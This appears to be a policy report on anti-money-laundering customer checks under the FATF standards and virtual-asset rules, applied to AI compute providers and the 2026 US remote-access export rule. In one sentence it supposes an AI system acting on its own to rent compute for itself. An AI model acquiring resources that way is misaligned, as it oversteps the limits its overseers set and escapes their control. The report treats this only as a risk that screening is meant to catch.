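Customer checks are more complicated when the customer is another bank. Small banks often send international payments through accounts at larger foreign banks, an arrangement known as correspondent banking. Under Recommendation 13, the larger bank must assess the smaller bank's controls, but it does not have to identify each of the smaller bank's customers. A weak check at the smaller bank can therefore let a criminal's payment into a well-run bank elsewhere.

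### From an unusual payment to the police

For four months Norvale behaves as expected. In the fifth month it receives 40 payments of just under €10,000 from private individuals. It forwards nearly all of the money on the same day to a company in a third country. The bank's software flags the account because the payments do not match the pattern Norvale described.

An employee reviews the payments, using the payer and recipient details that Recommendation 16 requires transfers to carry. In June 2025 the FATF revised the rule to make these details more uniform, and it gave the industry until the end of 2030 to adapt. The employee might also ask Norvale for invoices. If a question would alert the customer, the bank may skip it and file a report.

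Under Recommendation 20, a bank must promptly file a suspicious transaction report if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are proceeds of crime or linked to terrorist financing. There is no minimum amount, and attempted transactions count. The bank does not need to know which crime produced the money. Recommendation 21 protects employees who report in good faith from being sued for breach of confidence and forbids them to tell the customer about the report.

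Some countries also require automatic reports above a fixed amount. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), a history and critique of the American system, describes the United States' requirement since 1970 that banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress has never raised the figure, so inflation has brought far more ordinary transactions within the rule. People soon learned to split their deposits to stay below the limit, and Congress made that illegal. Reports based on suspicion are harder to avoid this way, because a series of payments just under the limit is itself suspicious.

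The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses reports from all regulated firms. In Norvale's case, another bank has already reported that two of the private payers appear to be victims of an investment fraud. Neither bank knew what the other had seen. The unit connects the reports, asks its counterpart abroad who owns the company that received the money, and learns that the owner is Ruiz's brother. It then sends its analysis to the police.

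A suspicious transaction report usually serves as intelligence, so the police still have to gather evidence that a court will accept. Bank records can help provide it. Recommendation 11 requires banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, and customer files for at least five years after the relationship ends. The records must be detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct each payment.

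A report does not automatically stop a payment, so the money may be gone by then. In the United Kingdom, a bank that fears committing a laundering offence can ask the authorities for consent before making the payment. They have seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally holds the payment for a further 31 days.

### Lawyers, accountants and formation agents

Somebody must have set up Norvale before it had a bank account. Recommendation 22 extends customer checks and record-keeping to company-formation agents and several other kinds of business outside finance, including casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers and accountants. Recommendation 23 extends the duty to report suspicions to these businesses. Virtual-asset firms, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, have similar duties under Recommendation 15.

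Lawyers' and accountants' duties depend on the task. A lawyer must check a client when forming a company, managing the client's money or arranging a property purchase, but not when defending the client in court. The defending lawyer also does not have to report information covered by professional secrecy. These exemptions protect the client's right to confidential advice, but a dishonest lawyer can exploit them by describing a business deal as legal advice.

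A formation agent may be the only person who ever meets a company's real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman found police and company registers to be weak alternatives, because police powers largely stop at the border and registers mostly file whatever they receive. If the agent recorded nothing, an investigator has nothing to obtain later. One agent told them in an earlier study that the firm could not give any information because it took none.

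Formation agents also have less reason than banks to be careful. A bank earns money from a customer for years and will have to explain any scandal to its regulator, whereas an agent may charge a few hundred dollars once and never hear from the customer again.

### Supervision and penalties

Recommendation 26 requires states to license or register financial firms, keep criminals from owning or managing them, and inspect them according to risk. Under Recommendation 27, supervisors must be able to demand documents, impose fines and suspend or withdraw a firm's licence. Recommendation 28 requires casinos to be licensed but allows lighter arrangements for most other gatekeepers. For example, a bar association may supervise lawyers if it has adequate powers.

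Recommendation 35 requires states to have penalties for firms that break these duties and for their directors and senior managers. The penalties can be large. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored over about six years. In July 2025 the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority fined Monzo, an online bank, £21.1 million for weak controls, under which some customers had opened accounts with implausible addresses such as Buckingham Palace.

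These cases show that a firm can neglect a legal duty it has had for years, and that supervisors eventually find some failures. The two fines don't show how many other firms would pass the same inspection.

Judge and Kashyap compare US banks with US money services businesses, such as firms that transfer money or cash cheques, which gives a better idea of what supervision adds. Bank supervisors examine banks' controls as part of their regular oversight. The Treasury delegated inspections of money services businesses to the tax authority, and reports suggest that its supervision is far from effective outside tax matters. Judge and Kashyap find that banks invest more in compliance and seem to comply better. Banks are also larger and richer, so supervision probably does not explain the whole difference.

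### The Global Shell Games experiment

Findley and colleagues tested customer checks directly by posing as customers, whereas governments often judge the checks by reading laws or counting prosecutions. In 2011 and 2012 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking to set up a company and asking what identity documents the customer would need.

The firms came from internet searches, because no complete list of formation agents existed. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries that were not tax havens. Findley and colleagues ran one experiment on 1,722 of the American firms and another on the rest.

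They invented 21 consultants who all wanted to limit their taxes and liability and to keep their business confidential. In the baseline email, which they called the placebo, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. They then changed one feature at a time and assigned the emails at random:

- In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement.
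- The terrorism version came from a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- Other versions mentioned the FATF's identification rule, warned of penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. It complied partly if it asked for weaker proof of identity, and failed if it offered a company without asking for any. Two people classified each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

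Across both experiments, 48 per cent of replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. The international sample gave these results:

| Email | Sent | No identification required | Certified identification required | No reply | Certified identification, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 34% |
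| FATF rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 33% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 32% |
| Extra money offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 28% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 37% |

Findley and colleagues turned the rates in the "No identification required" column into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an anonymous company. They calculated it by dividing 1 by the rate, so the placebo's rate of 0.087 gives a count of about 11.5. The count was almost the same for the corruption email, at 11.3. It rose to 18.5 for the terrorism email, but a would-be terrorist financier could still have found a willing seller.

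Findley and colleagues conclude that firms were remarkably insensitive to corruption risk, and they stress that fewer firms asked the risky customer for certified documents. The second point looks weaker among firms that replied, of which 33 per cent asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents, against 34 per cent for the placebo (last column of the table). Most of the fall in requests came from firms that did not reply. Comparing only the firms that replied loses some of the benefit of random assignment, but it suggests that firms avoided some risky customers and treated the others much as usual.

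The interpretation of non-replies therefore matters greatly. Findley and colleagues sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had ignored every earlier email, and 91 per cent of those in the international sample ignored that too, so most non-replies were evidently ordinary neglect. But firms left the terrorism email unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the placebo. Because the emails were assigned at random, their content is the likely reason, and some firms do seem to have screened customers by not replying.

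Offering extra money reduced the share of firms asking for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, a statistically significant fall, but did not produce more offers of anonymous companies. The result supports the claim that money made some firms less strict more than it supports the idea that firms would readily sell anonymity for a higher price.

The differences between countries were larger. The count was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, so anonymous companies were hardest to obtain in places with a reputation for secrecy. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification. Poor countries did better than rich ones, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. Findley and colleagues also report near-perfect records in several countries that regulated formation agents, which the United States did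 not do.

Telling firms about the FATF's rule or its penalties made little difference. In the American sample, by contrast, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut the share of firms offering anonymous companies from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Firms appear to worry more about an agency that can investigate them than about an international body that cannot. However, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

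The experiment has limits. The researchers never completed a purchase, so a firm might have asked for documents later. The study did not test banks, and an anonymous company is much less useful without a bank account. The emails predate the stricter version of Recommendation 24 by a decade. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 requests. They compared the results with data on how countries' rules had changed.

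Lokmat Times' *FATF warns of rising cyber-enabled fraud and widening money laundering* reports that the FATF still sees organised fraud networks hiding behind shell companies and wants company ownership to be more transparent.

### Money recovered and money spent

The best-known estimates of the whole system's results are discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 per cent of world output. It also estimated that authorities seized and froze much less than 1 per cent of the proceeds laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2 per cent.

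Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent and compliance costs at more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the amounts behind these figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

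The two interception rates imply nearly the same recoveries. If authorities stopped 0.2 per cent of $1.6 trillion, they recovered $3.2 billion. Pol's rate is lower mainly because his estimate of total criminal money is almost twice as large. Nobody can observe that total directly, so the rate depends on the estimate used. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits there, which is still very little but several times the global rates.

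Cost estimates are uncertain as well. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put the worldwide cost at about $206 billion for 2023, well below Pol's figure. The totals depend partly on which spending is counted. A bank would identify its borrowers and look for fraud even without the FATF, so only part of its spending results from the standards. Pol warns in his abstract that the data are "poorly validated".

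A more basic objection is that recovered money is a poor measure of success. Suppose customer checks discourage a tenth of all laundering and $3 trillion remains. The checks would then have prevented about $330 billion of laundering, but the interception rate would still be 0.1 per cent. Seizure figures also omit the convictions that bank records make possible, the tax those records help governments collect, and the extra effort criminals must make to avoid banks.

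This objection shows only that seizures are not enough to judge whether the checks deter much crime. Defenders of the system have no good measurement of deterrence either. Pol argues that the system never had specific, measurable targets for reducing crime, and that the FATF's later method of rating effectiveness does not make up for this. If criminals turned away by one bank use another, the first bank's refusal reduces its own risk without reducing crime.

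Judge and Kashyap's conclusion is more moderate than Pol's. They consider the American system clearly better than no rules, but find several signs that it falls far short of its potential. They also describe how effective controls conflict with civil liberties and access to banking. Stricter checks increase surveillance of innocent customers and can exclude people without the right papers. Whole countries can suffer when foreign banks withdraw.

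Recent evidence has not resolved the disagreement. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that financial crime persists even as reporting increases. In August 2025 the US financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, published an analysis of more than 137,000 reports that banks and other firms had filed over five years. It linked about $312 billion in suspicious transactions to Chinese money-laundering networks. Critics can point to how much suspicious money moved through regulated firms, but FinCEN could hardly have traced the networks on that scale without the reports.

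### Why finance can be screened at all

Even the weak results depend on conditions that took decades to build. Most large payments pass through firms that need a licence, and a bank that loses its licence loses its business. Supervisors therefore have a short list of firms to inspect and a threat that managers take seriously. By contrast, *Global Shell Games* found no list of formation agents in places where anyone could sell companies.

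Banks also see their customers repeatedly. Norvale passed the checks when it opened its account, and its papers raised no concerns. The bank became suspicious in the fifth month only because it could compare that month's payments with four months of ordinary ones. Financial intelligence units can improve such comparisons by telling banks which payment patterns criminal cases have linked to fraud. A gatekeeper that meets a customer only once has to rely on documents and the customer's story, both of which a careful criminal can prepare.

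The third condition is a shared place to report suspicions. A customer can divide its business among several banks so that each sees little, but all of them report to the same national unit, and the unit can ask its foreign counterparts for more information. Secrecy rules and legal protection make banks willing to share information they would otherwise withhold. The units can also receive too many reports to handle. Banks face penalties for failing to report and almost none for reporting too much, and American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2017 Europol found that authorities in the European Union investigated about a tenth of the reports they received.

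## How the FATF extended its rules to virtual-asset firms

When the FATF turned to cryptocurrency exchanges in the 2010s, they often had none of the licences, inspectors or long-standing customers that banks already had when the FATF wrote its first rules for them. Many exchanges were only a few years old and served customers worldwide from wherever they chose to register. Their customers could also pay one another without using any firm. These differences make the exchanges the nearest precedent for bringing a fast-moving technology industry under the FATF's standards.

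### The standard and whom it covers

In June 2014 the FATF published its first study of the risks of virtual currencies, and a year later it issued guidance aimed mainly at the exchanges that swap them for ordinary money. Neither document changed the FATF's standards. Its plenary amended Recommendation 15 to cover virtual assets in October 2018 and adopted an interpretive note with the detailed duties in June 2019. The FATF has reviewed progress every year since 2020 and published its seventh review in July 2026 (FATF, 2026).

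A virtual asset is a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer digitally and use for payment or investment. Bitcoin is one example. Another is a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a steady price, usually against the dollar. The FATF's term for firms that deal in virtual assets is "virtual-asset service provider". A person or company meets the definition by doing any of the following as a business on someone else's behalf:

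- exchanging virtual assets for ordinary money
- exchanging one virtual asset for another
- transferring virtual assets
- storing or managing them, which includes holding the keys that control them
- providing financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a virtual asset

Because the definition depends on what a firm does, it can cover a new kind of business without an amendment. It excludes people who trade only for themselves. Decentralised finance uses software to let people trade or lend without a company in the middle. The standards apply if somebody controls such an arrangement, but regulators struggle to find that person. Of the 142 states that answered this part of the FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any arrangement in their territory that met the definition, and only two had licensed or registered one.

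A state must license or register every virtual-asset firm created under its laws. It must keep criminals from owning or managing these firms, and it must look for and penalise unlicensed ones. A public authority, not a professional body, must supervise the firms. The firms have largely the same preventive duties as banks, but they must check one-off customers whose transactions exceed $1,000 or €1,000, while the threshold for banks is $15,000 or €15,000.

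A state may also ban the business, as China has done. The share of responding states with a full or partial ban rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2026. A state with a ban still has to find the firms that ignore it. By April 2026, evaluators had rated 22 of the 33 states with bans, and only six of the 22 were largely compliant with Recommendation 15.

### How the travel rule works

Most virtual assets move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that usually shows the wallets and the amount but no names. The travel rule applies Recommendation 16, the standard on payment transparency, to virtual assets, so that names and other data on the sender and recipient accompany each transfer between firms.

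If a customer of a Spanish exchange sends €5,000 in a stablecoin to a customer of a Kenyan exchange, the Spanish exchange must have the sender's name, account or wallet number, and another identifier such as an address. It must also have the recipient's name and wallet number. It must send these details to the Kenyan exchange immediately and securely, which it can do through a separate messaging system. Each exchange can then check the other's customer against sanctions lists, and investigators can later ask either exchange for the data.

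The rule works properly only if both exchanges apply it. In the 2026 survey, Spain reported that it had a travel-rule law, while Kenya reported that its law was still in progress. A Kenyan exchange might therefore have no legal duty to receive the data or act on it. The Spanish exchange could refuse the transfer and lose business, or send the money without knowing whether anyone would check the recipient. The industry calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect in different countries at different times.

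Some simple arithmetic shows how much late adopters can weaken checks elsewhere. If countries were the same size and transfers ran between them at random, and a share *p* of countries had the rule, it would apply at both ends of only *p*² of transfers. In the FATF's surveys, *p* was 39 per cent in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2026:

0.39² ≈ 15% and 0.83² ≈ 69%

These figures show why a state that adopted the rule early got little from it at first. They are not estimates of real coverage, since a few countries handle most of the trade.

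### Adoption from 2022 to 2026

The FATF measures progress by having evaluators rate each state's laws against Recommendation 15 and by asking states in a survey whether they have passed a travel-rule law.

| Year | Compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 15 | Travel rule in law |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 of 53 (23%) | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | 25 of 98 (26%) | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| 2024 | 33 of 130 (25%) | 65 of 94 (69%) |
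| 2025 | 41 of 138 (30%) | 85 of 117 (73%) |
| 2026 | 52 of 149 (35%) | 91 of 109 (83%) |

The ratings improved slowly even though the travel rule spread fast, partly because Recommendation 15 covers much more than the travel rule and partly because a rating can be several years old. The survey figures are also more favourable than the ratings because nobody verifies the answers, and the travel-rule question goes only to states that have decided to allow at least some virtual-asset business. The 91 states with a law are 44 per cent of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network, although 21 of the others don't need one because they ban the business completely.

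Some of the apparent progress between 2025 and 2026 arose because fewer states answered the survey. The share of responding states that had assessed the risks of virtual assets rose from 76 to 86 per cent, but their number stayed at 124. The number that had licensed or registered a firm also stayed the same, at 76 states.

Enforcement is further behind. Nearly eight years after the plenary amended Recommendation 15, 36 of the 91 states with a travel-rule law, or 40 per cent, had issued findings or taken other supervisory or enforcement action over it. The FATF thinks many states are still setting up supervision under recent laws. States have done more to supervise the industry in general. Of the 95 that require licences, 77 reported inspecting firms and 67 reported enforcement or other administrative action.

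Good laws do not guarantee close supervision. The Bahamas is the only jurisdiction rated fully compliant with Recommendation 15, a rating it received in 2022. That same year FTX, a large exchange headquartered there, collapsed after its managers had misused billions of dollars of customers' money. The collapse shows that a rating for laws is a poor guide to what happens inside firms, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong, because Recommendation 15 is about money laundering.

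### Firms that serve a country from abroad

An exchange can register in one country and serve customers in another. Under the interpretive note, the home state must license the firm, and the state where the customers live may also require a licence. The FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) reports that 37 of 80 states with licensing rules had used this option, based on a 2025 survey. The rest left supervision of foreign firms to other countries, where it might be weak or absent.

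OKX, one of the world's largest exchanges, sought out American customers even though its official policy was to block them. Its operating company was registered in Seychelles, and until November 2022 it let customers trade without identifying themselves. Even after it began to introduce checks, staff advised Americans on how to give false information. In February 2025 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Seychelles has since been rated largely compliant with Recommendation 15, so a similar firm would now face rules there, at least on paper.

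Authorities cannot always get customer information from an exchange's local office. When French and Spanish authorities asked exchanges in their countries about certain customers, some replied that another part of the group served them. In the Spanish cases, the supposed foreign branch was an outside company that only processed data. It had no licence as a virtual-asset firm, and it disputed a foreign authority's right to ask for customer information.

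Offshore firms can also hide behind licensed ones. In Estonia, an unlicensed firm opened accounts at a licensed exchange by posing as private individuals. It gave itself away by trading at machine speed in regular patterns and by using email addresses that contained the name of a trading platform. In such an arrangement, the larger exchange sees one customer and may know nothing about the people behind it, much as a large bank does not know every customer of the smaller banks it serves.

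States willing to act against offshore firms can prosecute them, publish warnings, have their apps removed from online stores and tell domestic banks not to deal with unlicensed exchanges. Cutting off access to banks can work because most customers eventually want ordinary money. In India, for example, offshore exchanges take deposits through domestic payment channels and pay customers out through locally registered firms, so the authorities can put pressure on companies within their jurisdiction.

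### Wallets without an intermediary

People can hold and send virtual assets without an exchange by using an unhosted wallet, to which only the user holds the keys. When two people with such wallets pay each other, no firm has a duty to identify them or report a suspicion. Exchanges still have duties when their customers send money to an unhosted wallet or receive it from one, but they lose control of the money once it has been sent.

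The FATF tried to measure how common these direct payments are but could not give a definitive figure, because the data from different companies differed too much. Of the 66 states that rated the risk in 2026, 58 called it high, yet only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed data on the market.

Stablecoins make direct payment more practical because their prices change little. The FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of illicit virtual-asset transactions by volume in 2025. Stablecoins can also be controlled in a way that Bitcoin cannot, because a company usually issues them and can build in the power to freeze tokens or block transfers to listed wallets, even when the wallets are unhosted. The report recommends that states require issuers to have such powers,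 but the FATF's standards contain no such requirement.

Criminals can respond to freezes by issuing their own tokens. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, the group launched a dollar stablecoin that it advertised as immune to freezing. US authorities found that Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts.

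### The accelerated review of 2026

By 2026 the FATF's members had decided that yearly reports were not enough. In response to the ministerial declaration of April 2026, the October plenary agreed to speed up implementation in the states that matter most to the market. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that these states will undergo a targeted review with faster follow-up, and that the FATF will publish the results in June and October 2027. The first results will appear more than eight and a half years after the change to Recommendation 15.

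The FATF keeps a table of the jurisdictions most important to the virtual-asset market. It lists the FATF's own members and other jurisdictions that have more than 0.25 per cent of world trading or are among the 30 with the most users. Together they account for about 97 per cent of the market (FATF 2026). Concentrating on them makes sense, but firms may move to the jurisdictions that make up the other 3 per cent.

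### What carries over to compute

A data centre can serve foreign customers just as an offshore exchange can. If a compute standard copied Recommendation 15 exactly, the main duty to license a provider would fall on the state where it was incorporated, even if all its chips were somewhere else. It would be better to also require a licence from the state where the chips are, because servers are much harder to move than a company's registration and the host state can inspect the building.

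Licensing by the customer's state would help less with computing power than it does with exchanges. India has a reason to act against offshore exchanges because Indians are often their victims. But a government whose companies rent chips abroad to avoid another country's restrictions may welcome this. The country imposing the restrictions could be home to neither the provider nor the customer, in which case it would need some other leverage over the provider, such as control of its chip supply.

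The travel rule has a less exact counterpart for compute. A compute provider can identify its direct customer without help from a second firm, so customer checks could be useful in the first country that adopted them. Resale would bring back the sunrise issue. A reseller could rent chips as an ordinary customer and rent them out to someone else, as the unlicensed firm in Estonia did with its accounts. A compute standard could require the reseller to pass its customers' identities to the chips' operator. That would work only if the reseller's country enforced the duty, or if the operator refused resellers that did not cooperate.

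Privately owned servers resemble unhosted wallets in that people can use both without going through a provider. The FATF warns that criminals may run open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own chips to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services. The comparison is close at that small scale but weakens as the amount of compute grows. Anyone can create a thousand wallets in an afternoon for almost nothing, whereas 10,000 advanced chips would cost $300 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. A purchase of that size leaves invoices and shipping records, and the seller can check the buyer.

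The timetable is the most worrying part of the precedent. A review seven years and nine months after the FATF amended Recommendation 15 showed that 40 per cent of the states with a travel-rule law had acted on it. Egan and Heim cite 55-million-fold growth in training compute. If that took 12 years, compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow about 100,000-fold in seven years and nine months. Cost and electricity may well slow this growth. Even so, the threshold that triggers a duty to identify customers would become outdated sooner than the duty itself, because a threshold that covers only the largest training runs when a standard is adopted could cover many ordinary ones by the time most states enforce it.

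Governments may be able to introduce customer checks faster for compute than for virtual assets. Anyone can create a new token, as Huione did, but only a few companies design advanced AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them. Governments could require those companies to sell only to data centres that check their customers, but tokens have no comparable supplier. Large data centres are also easy to find, because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Many states still struggle to identify the virtual-asset firms they must supervise. A compute supervisor would have this problem mainly with resellers and small providers.

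Tokens are easier to police than computing power in one respect, because a public blockchain keeps a permanent record. Investigators can trace a payment years later and sometimes connect a wallet to a person. No public ledger shows who used a chip or what they ran on it, so if a provider in a state that adopts the rules late keeps no records, the evidence is lost for good. States that could not yet supervise providers properly would therefore still gain by requiring them to keep customer and usage records from the start.

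## Customer checks by suppliers of computing power

After Egan and Heim published their scheme in 2023, the US government proposed broad customer checks for American cloud companies but did not complete them. In 2026 it brought in two narrower sets of checks, both of which depend on its control over chip exports.

### Egan and Heim's screening design

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply mainly to cloud companies, though they leave room to add sellers of hardware.

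The government would work with industry to set the threshold of total operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, explains that a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a first warning at 10²⁵ would let the provider ask questions when the customer had reached a tenth of the threshold.

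The checks resemble a bank's. According to Ansari, they cover the customer's beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose. Egan and Heim would also have providers look for signs of fraud. They also worry that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent compute for itself, a concern banks have rarely had. A provider should therefore confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind the account.

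Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn who was using large amounts of compute before deciding whom to refuse. They argued that a few chips in Chinese hands posed little strategic risk. The government could therefore allow most rentals and block only the most worrying ones, such as rentals above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

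Egan and Heim also expected providers to need one another's help to catch customers who split their work across several companies. Competitors who exchange customer data risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what providers could share.

### The 2024 cloud proposal and the January 2026 chip rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that came close to this design. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and make sure foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check had no minimum rental size, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one server, but it would not have applied to American customers.

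The proposal rested partly on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Ansari considers that order a useful precedent because it showed that governments can administer reporting by cloud companies, but adds that nobody had tested the reports against customers trying to deceive the provider. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so American cloud companies never had to start the checks under Biden's order.

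The next customer check came in January 2026, as a condition for selling some less powerful AI chips to China. The United States had previously presumed that it would refuse these sales, but it began to consider them case by case. Under the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the recipient must demonstrate sufficient security procedures, including screening of its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

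This makes a Chinese company responsible for screening customers under an American rule. The bureau can refuse the next licence if the company screens them badly, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect the company's customer files.

### Which rentals the remote-access rule covers

US rules have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could apparently still rent the chips in other countries. An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes how data centres in countries near China grew to meet the demand for rentals. The remote-access rule is the US government's response.

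The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. About two dozen countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

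Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The National Law Review article estimates how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is lower than that of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the United States never enforced. That rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. As chips improve, the new threshold will also cover orders of fewer chips, since 223 B300s already count for as much as 758 H100s.

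Unlike Egan and Heim's design, the US rule uses a measure, TPP, that does not account for how long a customer uses the chips. A restricted company that rents 2,000 H100s for one afternoon exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 757 stays just below it however long it keeps them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 757 H100s could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 382 days. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose systemic risk.

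An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own sites. The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", whether the links are physical or digital. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

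The rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must add up the compute of separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an alert by an international law firm. If the operator must, fifty small Chinese companies with 16 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, with 800 chips in total.

A smaller rental can fall under an older rule. Since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The bureau now interprets this phrase to include a restricted company that uses more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. Under this interpretation, a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a data centre with only 400 H100s if a Chinese company used 300 of them.

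Neither rule covers compute rented from a data centre inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals. Under these rules, the United States therefore expects a data centre in Poland to carry out customer checks that it does not expect of one in Virginia.

### What the supplier and the data centre must find out

A dealer that wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Poland must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and must be able to show that information to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

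The ownership question is wider than the licence requirement. A licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Dutch company with a small Chinese shareholder would not normally be a restricted company. The data centre still has to ask about the shareholder, and the wording sets no minimum stake like the 25 per cent that banks commonly use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's alert, interprets the note on customer checks as using "ultimate parent" broadly, to cover control as well as ownership.

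If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, that is a red flag for the dealer. Unless the dealer resolves it before the sale, the bureau will presume that the dealer knew of a prohibited use. Even without this presumption, "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A dealer therefore gains nothing by not asking questions, whereas a compute reseller that asked none could often escape liability for an offence modelled on Recommendation 5.

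Wilfully breaching US export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The United States therefore already has something close to a compute-supply offence for hardware under its control, and customer checks can help prove what the supplier knew.

The arrangement resembles correspondent banking, because the dealer assesses the data centre's checks rather than identifying the customers itself. It also gives the bureau a way to influence a Polish company that has no American supervisor. If the company will not check its customers, careful dealers will stop selling it chips. The weakness is that the dealer wants the sale and sees only what the data centre chooses to provide.

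Suppliers must sometimes look beyond their direct customers. The rule also applies if a supplier knows that a customer from an unrestricted country is using the compute to train or help train models for a restricted company, or to provide it with models. A French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Poland and supplies its model to a Chinese carmaker might bring the data centre under the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms to get this information about their customers' business.

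Even if the sale needs no licence, the dealer must tell the data centre that a later change of use may need one. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the owner or operator needs authorisation if it begins serving restricted companies above the threshold, even though the chips do not move. This also applies to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

One exception covers compute used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. This compute needs no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the report must state the customer's name, the amount of compute and the checks performed. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

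### The 90-day deadline and the dispute over authority

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if it wants to continue.

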